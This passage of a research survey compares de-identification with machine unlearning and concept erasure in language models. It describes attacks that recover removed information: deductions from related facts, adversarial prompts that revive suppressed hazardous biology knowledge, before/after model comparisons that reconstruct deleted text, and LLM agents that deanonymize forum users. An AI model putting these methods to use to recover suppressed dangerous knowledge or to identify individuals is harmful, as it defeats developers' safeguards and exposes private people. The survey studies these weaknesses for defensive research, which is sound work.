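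Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that de-identification methods can fail even when a publisher treats every column as part of the quasi-identifier. This was the one defence their supporters had left, and it was meant to ensure that no auxiliary information would single out a record. It can fail because publishers want to keep their data useful, so they make it no less precise than the rule requires, and doing so reveals information.

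For example, suppose a publisher groups two patients by age, using a five-year band if both ages fit in one and a ten-year band otherwise. If the release gives both ages as 30–39, one patient must be between 30 and 34 and the other between 35 and 39, or the publisher would have used a five-year band. An attacker who knows that one of them is 32 can then infer that the other is between 35 and 39.

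Cohen proved that for some kinds of data, an attacker can use this reasoning to undo much of the protection in any scheme that blurs values step by step and stops as soon as the rule is met. The proof does not show that every real dataset is this vulnerable, but Cohen also attacked a k-anonymous dataset that the online course provider edX had published about its students. He identified three of them from LinkedIn profiles, and thousands more were potentially exposed.

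### What US health law requires

The privacy rule of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospitals and insurers share health data freely once they have de-identified it by one of two methods.

The "safe harbor" route requires the data holder to remove a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifier. The list includes names, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers, every part of a date except the year, ages over 89, and most geographic detail below the state level. The holder may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

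The other route is "expert determination". Someone with suitable statistical training must find that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a person is very small, even with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. The rule does not give a number for "very small". An expert can leave in more detail than the list allows, but can also require removing something the list omits.

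Safe harbor would have stopped the attack on Weld as Sweeney carried it out, because his record would have shown only his year of birth and the first three digits of his ZIP code. It is also simple to apply and audit. But it places few limits on the medical details in a record. Rocher and colleagues cite earlier work in which diagnosis codes, year of birth, sex and ethnicity singled out patients in genomic studies, and safe harbor generally allows a hospital to publish all four.

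Data shared alongside de-identified records can also raise the risk of re-identification. Health organisations often attach tokens, which are codes that let them match a patient's records without exchanging names. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* (2025) simulates sharing these tokens together with de-identified demographics. It uses artificial national populations built from the voter lists of three states, with three-digit ZIP codes that met the 20,000-person minimum. Re-identification rates rose sharply as the simulated population grew. The simulation treats some attributes as independent when they may not be, so its results are better evidence of the trend than of the exact risk.

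### How often attacks succeed

Defenders of de-identification say that the famous cases are misleading. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam and colleagues (2011) reviewed the published attacks and found few successful ones on data de-identified to a proper standard. Most of the attacks were on data with much weaker protection.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* makes the same case about the Personal Genome Project. It calls Sweeney's work important but does not accept it as an indictment of de-identification, because the volunteers' profiles gave full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes, which safe harbor forbids. AOL likewise released people's searches without removing even the Social Security numbers. Critics add that Weld was an unusually easy target because he was a public figure whose hospital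 visit had been reported in the newspapers.

The attackers also named few people. Sweeney named one governor in her first attack, the *New York Times* named one AOL user, and Narayanan and Shmatikov matched two people on IMDb. Most of the alarming percentages in this field measure the share of people who are unique, which is usually well above the share an attacker could name.

These points show that careful de-identification greatly reduces the risk. But the small numbers partly reflect limits researchers set themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov stopped at a few dozen IMDb users to respect the site's rules, and they point out that a real attacker might ignore them. A review of published attacks also leaves out successful attacks that were never disclosed.

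Rocher and colleagues mention two serious cases from 2016, after the 2011 review. Journalists identified politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of three million Germans, and learned about their health and sexual preferences. The Australian health department published de-identified medical records for 10% of the population, and researchers re-identified some of the records six weeks later.

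Another common defence is that published data is nearly always incomplete, so an attacker who finds a match can never be sure it is the right person. Rocher and colleagues give the example of an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds one record that fits an employee's birth date, sex, ZIP code and diagnosis. The insurer can reply that the record might be someone else's, because the employee could be one of the 99,000 customers whose records were not published.

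They answer this with a model that estimates the chance that anyone else in the population fits. To check its predictions, they trained it on 1% samples of populations for which they had the complete data. Among people it gave a more than 95% chance of being unique, about 6.7% on average were not. An attacker can therefore often tell a reliable match from a doubtful one, and the employee cannot plausibly deny a reliable one. The model assumes a representative sample. The patients of a single hospital are not representative, but an attacker could train the model on census data instead.

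The two sides are partly answering different questions. El Emam's review measures how often attacks have worked, which a hospital needs to know when it weighs the benefits of sharing data against the risk. A guarantee has to hold for each person and for attacks that nobody has tried yet. The record offers little support for such a guarantee, because publishers cannot know what auxiliary information will become available and cannot take the data back when it does.

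### Language models as re-identifiers of text

Until recently, large-scale attacks needed structured data. Investigators could identify the author of an anonymous post from passing remarks about a job or a home town, but this took hours of skilled work for each person, so identifying most people wasn't worth the effort. Language models can now do much of this work cheaply.

A document can still be traced to its source after names are removed. In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, Lison and Anderson (2025) studied an attacker who has the original collection and searches it for phrases from the redacted text. They indexed 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Of the distinct eight-word phrases, 93% occurred in only one judgment, so searching for almost any intact sentence finds its source.

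Asking a small language model to reword the whole text broke only 40–50% of the direct links. Lison and Anderson broke many more by listing every phrase that occurred in fewer than k documents and having the model rewrite those phrases until none were left. This applies k-anonymity to wording. Their method stops word-for-word searches, but they acknowledge that an attacker can still find the original by searching by meaning, and that preventing this would generally distort the text too much for it to be useful.

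An attacker with a modern language model may not need the original collection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They had a model summarise each user's posts and removed names, user names and personal links from the summary. They then gave the summary to an agent, a language model that can search the web, and asked it to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

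These users had not tried to hide who they were, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. A smaller test used partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agent worked on the 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be correct. They had to check the matches by hand, so the true number is uncertain.

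Lermen and colleagues also built a pipeline that can compare large numbers of accounts. One model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, a fast search finds the most similar profiles, and another model uses reasoning to select the matching profile, if any. It also gives a confidence score so that the attacker can discard doubtful matches. At a threshold where 99% of the matches were correct, the pipeline linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, while an adaptation of the Netflix attack linked 0.1%. Extraction and search alone linked 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning step.

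Matching people across film discussion groups on Reddit was much harder. At the same threshold, the pipeline linked 2.8% of users and the older method linked none.

In these tests, everyone the attacker looks for is among the candidates, so the matches look more reliable than they often would be in practice. At the 99% setting, the pipeline gives a wrong name for about 0.46% of the people it looks for. If an attacker ran it on 10,000 accounts, only 100 of which had a true match among the candidates, and it made mistakes at the same rate on the accounts without a match, it would identify about 45 people correctly and wrongly name about 45 others. This is less of a problem for an attacker who searches the whole web, because most people have left some trace there.

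The models have lowered the cost of identifying people enough for an attacker to try it on everyone, though Lermen and colleagues do not claim that the models notice things a skilled investigator would miss. The researchers note that withholding structured data has been the only generally effective way to protect it, and argue that publishers should likewise reconsider releasing text.

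## Reconstructing removed information from what remains

De-identification and feature ablation both remove the items on a list, and an attacker may be able to recover the secret from what was not on it. The parts of the two cases correspond as follows:

| | De-identified records | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | names and other listed identifiers | selected features |
| Left in place, but revealing in combination | quasi-identifiers such as ZIP code, birth date and sex | correlated features and related facts |
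| Added by the attacker | auxiliary information such as a voter list | what the user puts in the prompt, and what the model still knows |

The problem in the last row looks worse for language models. Sweeney had to buy a voter list to find the governor's record, but a language model already holds a lot of auxiliary information in the same weights as the secret, and it can also do the matching.

Most of the experiments below removed information by fine-tuning. They are still relevant to ablation because they test what an attacker can do with the facts that remain, and ablation is meant to leave nearly everything else in place.

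### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a model must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use this invented family to show how two other facts can give the answer away:

- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

The rule that connects them is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

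Substituting Camila for X, Wyatt for Y and Xavier for Z gives the removed fact. The rule can fail, because Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, but an attacker who relied on it would usually be right.

To block this deduction, the developer has to remove one of the two facts, although nobody asked to remove either. The model may also know that Wyatt's mother is Camila, which is the same relation in reverse. If Wyatt has a sister and the model knows who her mother is, it could deduce the relation from that too. The developer then has to block deductions of every extra fact they remove, because the model may be able to deduce those as well.

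Wu and colleagues say that a method "deeply" unlearns a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K − U, R)

Here K is the set of facts the model knew, U is the set it has lost, and R is a list of rules. Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. The definition is only as good as the list of rules, just as k-anonymity is limited by the publisher's choice of quasi-identifier.

In a 2024 study, researchers fine-tuned four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Making a single fact impossible to deduce from the rest could require removing more than ten facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage. But when the methods removed at least 80% of a set of facts sufficient to prevent the deduction, even the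 best combination of method and model kept only 77% of the facts outside that set on average. Removing 80% may not be enough either, since one remaining fact can complete a deduction.

Real facts seldom come with a list of rules. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, asked unlearned models about facts related to each target and kept the ones that the models still held with some confidence. They gave chains of up to three of these facts to a stronger model, which rated from 0 to 5 how well they supported the removed fact. Their score is

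effectiveness = (rating before − rating after) / rating before

In most settings, this score was at least 20% lower than one based on the removed fact alone. For example, NPO's score on a Qwen model fell from 0.389 to 0.244. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because the methods had barely worked. One score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007.

One removed fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still retained the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge model inferred the removed fact from these two. This inference could have been wrong, since an architect need not have designed every building a client owns, but a good guess may be enough for an attacker.

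### Removing the supporting facts as well

A developer could respond by removing the supporting facts too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried this on much larger models, using relationships among the characters in Harry Potter. They searched each model for chains of facts that supported a target, then removed either every fact in those chains or a "minimum cut", the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. Each fact was weighted by the model's confidence in it, so the cut spared the facts with the highest confidence.

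The table shows their results with NPO for 100 targets. A chain's strength is the model's confidence in its weakest fact, and "support removed" measures how far that confidence fell, averaged over the chains. "Nearby facts" is the share of related questions that the model answered as it had before. All scores have a maximum of 1.

| Model | What the developer removed | Support removed | Nearby facts | Reasoning test |
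|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | targets and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 4 31B | targets only | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 4 31B | targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | targets and minimum cut | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |

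The perfect score on Gemma came from a model that no longer worked. The minimum cut kept the model usable but left much of the support in place. It also worked less well as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

A cut can break only the chains that the search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a reference graph built from the books contained 2,794. Using the model's answers alone, the researchers found only 828. They found the rest by also reading names out of its intermediate layers, including names that the answers never mentioned. A developer who relies on a model's answers to decide which related features to ablate would probably miss many of them.

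These scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they can't show whether the model has lost a supporting fact or only stopped stating it.

### Hints scattered through the training data

Developers can also keep a fact out of the training data, but a model may infer it from other documents during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between real cities and a place labelled only "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no training example said so, and every city in the examples was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The model then correctly answered questions about which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there much more often than it would have by guessing.

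As in a linkage attack, the distances identify Paris only when combined. One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known city. A second usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third shows which one is correct. The model made this inference without writing out any reasoning, so nobody reading its output would have seen it happen.

The researchers used about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all of the same simple kind, whereas real hints are usually fewer and less uniform. The models were unreliable on more complex problems, such as learning certain mathematical functions. They are also old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. Related work cited in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour when asked.

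Exact retraining would not prevent this kind of inference, because the documents that remain could still contain the hints.

### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

Users can also supply a removed concept themselves by defining it with concepts the model still has. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must not discuss tigers. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs to describe zebras. A user can define a new word as "a big striped cat" and ask questions about it. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

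The same problem affects a model that never saw a tiger in training, so even exact retraining does not solve it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to keep a model from using dangerous knowledge must also filter prompts and answers for as long as the model is in use. They expect such filters to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

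This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it explicitly excludes unlearning for privacy. That makes sense, because a user who types a patient's diagnosis into the prompt already knows it and gains nothing when the model repeats it. A guarantee depends on how much the user gets back beyond what they put in, which is a lot if they supply a definition and receive pages of competent reasoning.

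Many unlearning methods also stop a model from using the removed information when a user supplies it. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) used six methods to remove facts about TOFU's invented authors, then put those facts in the prompt and asked about them. On a small Gemma model, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%. After RMU, the model responded to one question with meaningless repeated syllables, although the answer was in the prompt.

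Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect, since people may want help with their own records after having them removed from the model. They added a term to the training loss that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's when the prompt contains the removed fact. RMU's score with the fact in the prompt rose from below 0.05 to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen. Across the three methods they modified, the scores without the fact in the prompt changed by only two or three percentage points on average. A developer can therefore largely choose whether a model may use removed facts that a user supplies. The model probably should be able to use an invented author's biography, but a developer would want to prevent it from using dangerous knowledge.

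A clamp triggered by the topic would probably also disrupt answers when a user supplies the removed text, because the text would activate the features. Describing the topic in unfamiliar terms, as in the tiger example, might avoid triggering the clamp.

### Prompts that help without giving the answer

Related material in a prompt can also help a model recover information that unlearning seemed to have removed. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested unlearned models with related questions and answers in the prompt, and with several kinds of adversarial prompt. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and a variant of NPO called SimNPO reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 25%. Under the most effective adversarial prompts, accuracy rose to only 28% after RMU, but to 60% after SimNPO.

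RMU was robust, but it also made models worse at answering safe questions. Diamant and colleagues used a language model to write 100 safe questions on closely related biology, and the original Llama answered all of them correctly. After RMU it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. RMU may have been too strong here, since general knowledge also fell from 60% to 40%. On another model, Zephyr-7B, RMU barely affected general knowledge, but accuracy on the safe biology questions still fell from 98% to 47%. Related knowledge helps attackers, but biology students need it too, so the developer has to decide how much of it to give up.

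Whether a model reveals a fact it has learned can depend on the form of the request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a model which had learned facts from one kind of sentence gave no correct answers when asked for them as a list. Rewriting the request to end in "is" raised accuracy to about 95%. The researchers got a similar result when they kept the list request but replaced one internal state, which they call the context state, with the one produced by the sentence form. The reverse swap reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

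Much of the effect came from a single direction, and a direction found using other kinds of facts restored 91% of answers about capital cities. A random state of the same size restored none. One direction that works for so many facts cannot contain all their answers, so the model must still have held them. This avoids the main weakness of the clamp-recovery experiments, where the search may have supplied the answer. It also shows how a prompt could bring back a hidden fact without containing any part of it.

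### Comparing the model before and after

Deleting information can itself reveal it. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model that reveals only the sum of its training records. If the sum is 412 before a deletion and 371 afterwards, the deleted record was 41. This works even if the model was retrained perfectly, and even though neither sum alone reveals the record.

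*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated a version of this attack on classifiers. The attacker first trains similar models and deletes records from them to learn how deletion changes a model's outputs. The attacker then runs a person's record through the old and new versions of the target model, compares the class probabilities, and judges whether the developer deleted that record.

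On one decision-tree classifier, an ordinary attack on the original model could tell no better than chance whether a record had been in the training data. The comparison attack, which uses the model's answers from before and after the deletion, scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The deletion therefore exposed people whom the original model had protected fairly well. The attacker needs no access to the weights and can save the old model's answers before the deletion. Publishing only the predicted class stopped the attack, as did differential privacy, but publishing the top class with its probability did not.

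These early experiments used much simpler models than today's chatbots. Gao and colleagues also recovered whole deleted sentences, but only from language models that predict each word from the one or two words before it.

*Unlearned but not Forgotten* (2025) applied the comparison to large language models, including exactly retrained ones. According to *TRACE* (2026), the attacker needs the opening words of the deleted text and recovers the rest from the difference between the two models' probabilities.

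The newer attack in *TRACE* needs no opening words, but in its main form it requires the weights of both versions. A language model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and unlearning often changes only the vectors of tokens that occur in the removed text. Comparing the two versions therefore gives the attacker a list of those tokens. The attack then builds sentences from the list, one token at a time, and ranks them by

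score = (P_after − P_before) / (P_before)^A

P is perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability, and the exponent A grows with the text's length. A high score means the old model gives the sentence a high probability and the new model gives it a low one.

After NPO removed eight news sentences from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack reproduced 95% of them word for word. When NPO removed 128 sentences, the attack reproduced 74%. Compressing the unlearned model to 4-bit precision did not change the 95% rate for eight sentences.

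Interpreting these numbers requires some care because the attacker has the original model, which still contains the text. The comparison mainly shows the attacker where to look. The researchers had trained the original models on the data for five rounds, and the attack worked better with more rounds, so it would probably recover less of a text that a model had seen only once.

In a weaker form of the attack, the attacker sees only the probabilities that the two versions give to each token. This restriction reduced exact reconstruction from 76% to 55% on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Retraining without the removed text gave much better protection than NPO. In one comparison, the attack with full access to the weights rebuilt 51% of the sentences after NPO and 5% after retraining.

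*TRACE* excludes methods that only suppress outputs, so it does not test run-time ablation. A clamp leaves the token vectors unchanged, so the attacker could not get the word list from them. But the clamp's settings would show which features the developer considered sensitive. Even a user who saw only the answers could compare them with older answers to find out which topics the developer had blocked.

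### A standard that covers earlier answers

In 2020, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan proposed a standard called deletion compliance, which accounts for what people saw before a deletion. It compares a world where a person hands over data and later asks for its deletion with one where the person never hands it over. The data holder complies if the two worlds are nearly indistinguishable to someone who sees both the data holder's final state and everything outsiders observed along the way.

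Perfect retraining can fail this standard because the answers that outsiders saw before the deletion may have depended on the data, so protection has to begin before anyone asks for a deletion.

Gao and colleagues prove that deletion compliance rules out all the attacks they study. They also define a weaker version that lets outsiders learn that a deletion took place and assumes they can query the model but not inspect its internal state. This version still rules out the attacks, and differential privacy with strong settings is enough to meet it, though this approach is less efficient and needs more training data.

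Run-time ablation cannot meet the full standard because the developer's stored weights still depend on the deleted data. It could meet the weaker standard only if the model's answers hardly depended on that data before the ablation, so there was little to remove.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A hospital cannot recall a dataset once people have copied it, as AOL found with its search logs. A company that hosts its own model can add another ablation when someone finds a leak, limit how many questions a user may ask, and watch for suspicious series of questions. These measures reduce harm, although a new ablation does not affect answers that users have already saved. A developer who publishes the weights can no longer rely on these measures and, much like the hospital, cannot recall the copies.

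The two kinds of removal also hide different things. De-identification hides whose diagnosis is in a record, while ablation leaves the person's name in the model and tries to hide the diagnosis. An attacker facing an ablated model can already name the person and has to work out the diagnosis, rather than find the right record among thousands. Estimates of how many people are unique by birth date and ZIP code are therefore of little use for predicting how often ablation will fail. A closer parallel is the weakness that l-diversity and t-closeness address, where an attacker infers someone's diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs.

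How easily someone can deduce removed information depends on the kind of information. As Hu and colleagues point out, nobody can work out one person's social insurance number from another person's number or from a birthday. But knowledge of how to carry out a cyberattack overlaps heavily with ordinary computer security, and someone may be able to rebuild it from harmless pieces. Results for one kind of information may therefore not carry over to the other. In earlier work, rounding a model's weights brought back removed factual knowledge, but it recovered little of the private information in Hu and colleagues' tests.

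Personal information, like technical information, can sometimes be deduced from the facts that remain. A list of prescriptions may reveal a private diagnosis, and Camila Flores's family tree reveals her child. Arbitrary values such as identity numbers are the hardest to deduce, because the remaining facts give an attacker almost no clues to them. The developer still has to remove the number itself, and the audit of invented profiles showed that a model can stop stating such values while its output probabilities still reveal many of their characters.

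## Theorems on erasing information from activations

Unlike a test, a theorem can rule out every attack of a given kind. Researchers have proved several such theorems about concept erasure, which means editing a vector so that nobody can predict some property from it. Most of these researchers wanted to stop automated decisions from depending on gender or race, but the same mathematics applies to a diagnosis.

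### Removing one direction after another

The earliest methods closely resemble the ablation of a single feature. Researchers who represented words as vectors found the direction that best separated pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from every word that has no explicit gender. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words with the strongest male or female associations and automatically sorted their edited vectors into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 such words also predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

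The information survived because removing one direction hardly changes which words are close to each other. "Nurse" no longer pointed towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which are also associated with women.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed many directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), first trains a linear classifier to predict the property. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, w · x, and compares it with a threshold. INLP then removes the part of each vector that lies along w:

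x ← x − (w · x / w · w) w

The weighted sum is now zero for every vector, which makes this classifier useless. A classifier with different weights may still succeed, so INLP trains another one on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

After 35 rounds of erasure on word vectors, linear classifiers' accuracy in predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

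### The LEACE theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when linear prediction becomes impossible. Let X be an activation and let Z be the secret, for example 1 if a patient has diabetes and 0 if not. A linear predictor outputs a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and a loss function penalises it for being wrong. The theorem covers all convex losses, which include the standard ones such as squared error. For these losses, no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction if and only if

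Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = 0 for every coordinate i

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the secret is whether a patient has diabetes, zero covariance between the activations and the secret means that patients with diabetes have the same average activation as patients without it. Researchers then say the activations "linearly guard" the secret.

The first half of the proof assumes that both groups have the same average activation. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on each group is at least its loss at that average. Its output there is the same for both groups, so a constant predictor with that output does at least as well. For the second half, if the averages differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to a constant predictor lowers at least one standard loss.

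Many edits bring the covariance to zero, including one that replaces every activation with the same vector. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does it with the smallest average squared change that any linear map plus a constant can achieve:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that covaries with the secret, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. If the secret is a yes-or-no fact and the activations vary in every direction, the formula simplifies to

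r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where c lists the covariances between the coordinates and the secret, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE therefore removes only one dimension for such a secret. To hide a word's part of speech, which had 18 possible values, it removed 17 dimensions from the activations of BERT, an older language model. INLP removed 360 and still left linear classifiers better than guessing.

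In another test on BERT, LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting gender from short biographies. Their accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee concerns averages over a whole population. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender can be hidden across a dataset but still readable among the nurses in it. An attacker who knows someone's profession could exploit this. Attackers can also choose prompts unlike the texts the developer used to compute the averages.

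### A secret stored in two signs

Suppose two coordinates, X₁ and X₂, are each set to +1 or −1 by separate tosses of a fair coin. The protected information is whether their signs agree.

| X₁ | X₂ | Do the signs agree? | X₁ × X₂ | 0.4 + 0.1(X₁ + X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | +1 | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 | 0.4 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 | 0.4 |

The average activation is (0, 0) whether the signs agree or disagree, so neither coordinate covaries with the secret and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. Multiplying the two coordinates still reveals the secret every time, because the product is positive when the signs agree and negative when they disagree.

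Even a linear predictor can do better than guessing here if we count right answers instead of measuring loss. The last column of the table gives the output of one such predictor, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. If we read any output above 0.5 as a yes, the predictor is right in three of the four rows. Its average squared error is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5, because its output in the second row is so far off. The theorem allows this because it compares only losses.

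The gap can be much larger. Suppose that 99 of every 100 patients with diabetes have +1 in some coordinate and the other has −99, while the signs are reversed for patients without diabetes. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but the sign of this coordinate gives the right diagnosis for 99% of patients.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe a similar problem in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. A predictor that always gives the correct answer a probability just above one half has perfect accuracy, but its loss is barely better than chance. Developers checking whether a secret is readable should therefore measure accuracy as well as loss.

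### What later layers can recover

The layers of a transformer are not linear, so a later layer can make a linearly erased secret easy to read again. For the two signs, an MLP needs only two neurons to compute

max(0, X₁ + X₂) + max(0, −X₁ − X₂)

The result is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on the next layer would recover the secret perfectly.

Some researchers had assumed that a linear classifier could not leak a property that had been linearly erased from its input vectors. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell used data much like the two-sign example to show that it can if it has more than two classes. Such a classifier computes one weighted sum for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. With four classes, it can identify each of the four combinations of signs, which reveals whether the signs agree.

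They also proved that a classifier with only two classes leaks very little. But the proof assumes that thresholded predictions from the erased vectors also cannot recover the protected information, which LEACE does not ensure. In the table, a single yes-or-no output predicts that information correctly three times out of four.

To test this, they erased gender from BERT's activations for the biographies until linear classifiers did at most two percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. A classifier with four to eight classes, trained to leak gender, then recovered it perfectly. Ordinary classifiers that had to choose between two professions leaked much less. A language model chooses each token from many thousands of options, so its output layer has more than enough classes to leak a secret this way.

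### Perfect erasure and what it costs

Non-linear attacks fail too if the edited activation is statistically independent of the secret, which means that their mutual information is zero. Nothing computed from the activation alone can then reveal the secret, because for any function f

I(f(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much of the original activation can survive such an edit. If r(X) is independent of Z, then

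I(r(X); X) ≤ H(X | Z)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the secret is known. In the two-sign example, the four equally likely activations have two bits of uncertainty, and one bit remains once we know whether the signs agree. An edit can reach this limit by keeping X₁ and setting X₂ to zero, because one sign alone gives no information about whether the two agree. But the model then loses the second sign, which was harmless on its own and which it may have needed.

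The drawback is more serious when the secret is a fact about a person. Suppose an activation identifies one of four patients, two of whom have diabetes. An attacker with a list of diagnoses could look up whether the patient has diabetes, as could a later layer that stores the same list. A perfect edit would have to give each patient with diabetes the same activation as a patient without it. The model could then tell the two pairs apart, but not the people within each pair. This requirement is the strictest form of t-closeness, with t equal to zero, which has the same drawback.

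Reaching the limit takes strong assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues require a finite number of possible activations with known probabilities, and no activation may occur with two different values of the secret. Each value of the secret must also have the same set of probabilities, assigned to different activations. Without this last condition, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. For real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples.

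*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the approach to continuous activations by transforming each group's activations until all the groups have the same distribution. The transformation depends on which group each activation belongs to, so the proof assumes a perfect classifier. Real groups overlap, and Saillenfest shows that the resulting classification errors prevent the method from converging exactly.

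The newest method avoids this problem by never having to guess the secret when it erases. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to turn an activation into a code and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the secret. The training loss is

loss = squared rebuilding error + λ · HSIC(code, secret)

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, detects both linear and non-linear dependence. With suitable settings, its true value is zero only if the code and the secret are independent. The first term pushes the code to keep everything except the secret, because the second network is given the secret directly.

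They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the secret, no other independent code could keep more of the activation. But the theorem assumes this independence, and they acknowledge that training may not achieve it. The theorem also assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the secret, which is false for gender and profession, and for most pairs of medical facts.

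The method still works well in tests. Classifiers trained on the edited BERT activations could predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, but could predict profession with 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% and 61% with the two versions of Obliviator, the previous best method.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that after the best earlier methods were applied, non-linear classifiers could still predict the erased property with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Some of those methods apply a fixed non-linear transformation and then erase the property linearly. Akbari and colleagues explain that this protects only against linear predictors in the transformed space, so an attacker can use a different transformation.

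They also found that the loss of accuracy depends on the model. Obliviator could erase gender from the activations of DeepSeek-LLM-7B with only a small loss of accuracy on professions, provided it had the profession labels, while the loss on BERT was larger. Part of the loss therefore comes from how a particular model mixes gender and profession, and better models may reduce it.

When the concepts themselves are entangled, some damage is unavoidable. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves this for unlearning in image generators:

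damage to neighbouring concepts ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is zero for perfect erasure, κ measures how entangled the removed concept is with neighbouring concepts, and L is a constant. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure must damage the neighbours. Results from thirteen existing methods were consistent with this bound. The theorem is about images, but a developer who wants to remove dangerous biology knowledge and keep textbook biology has much the same problem.

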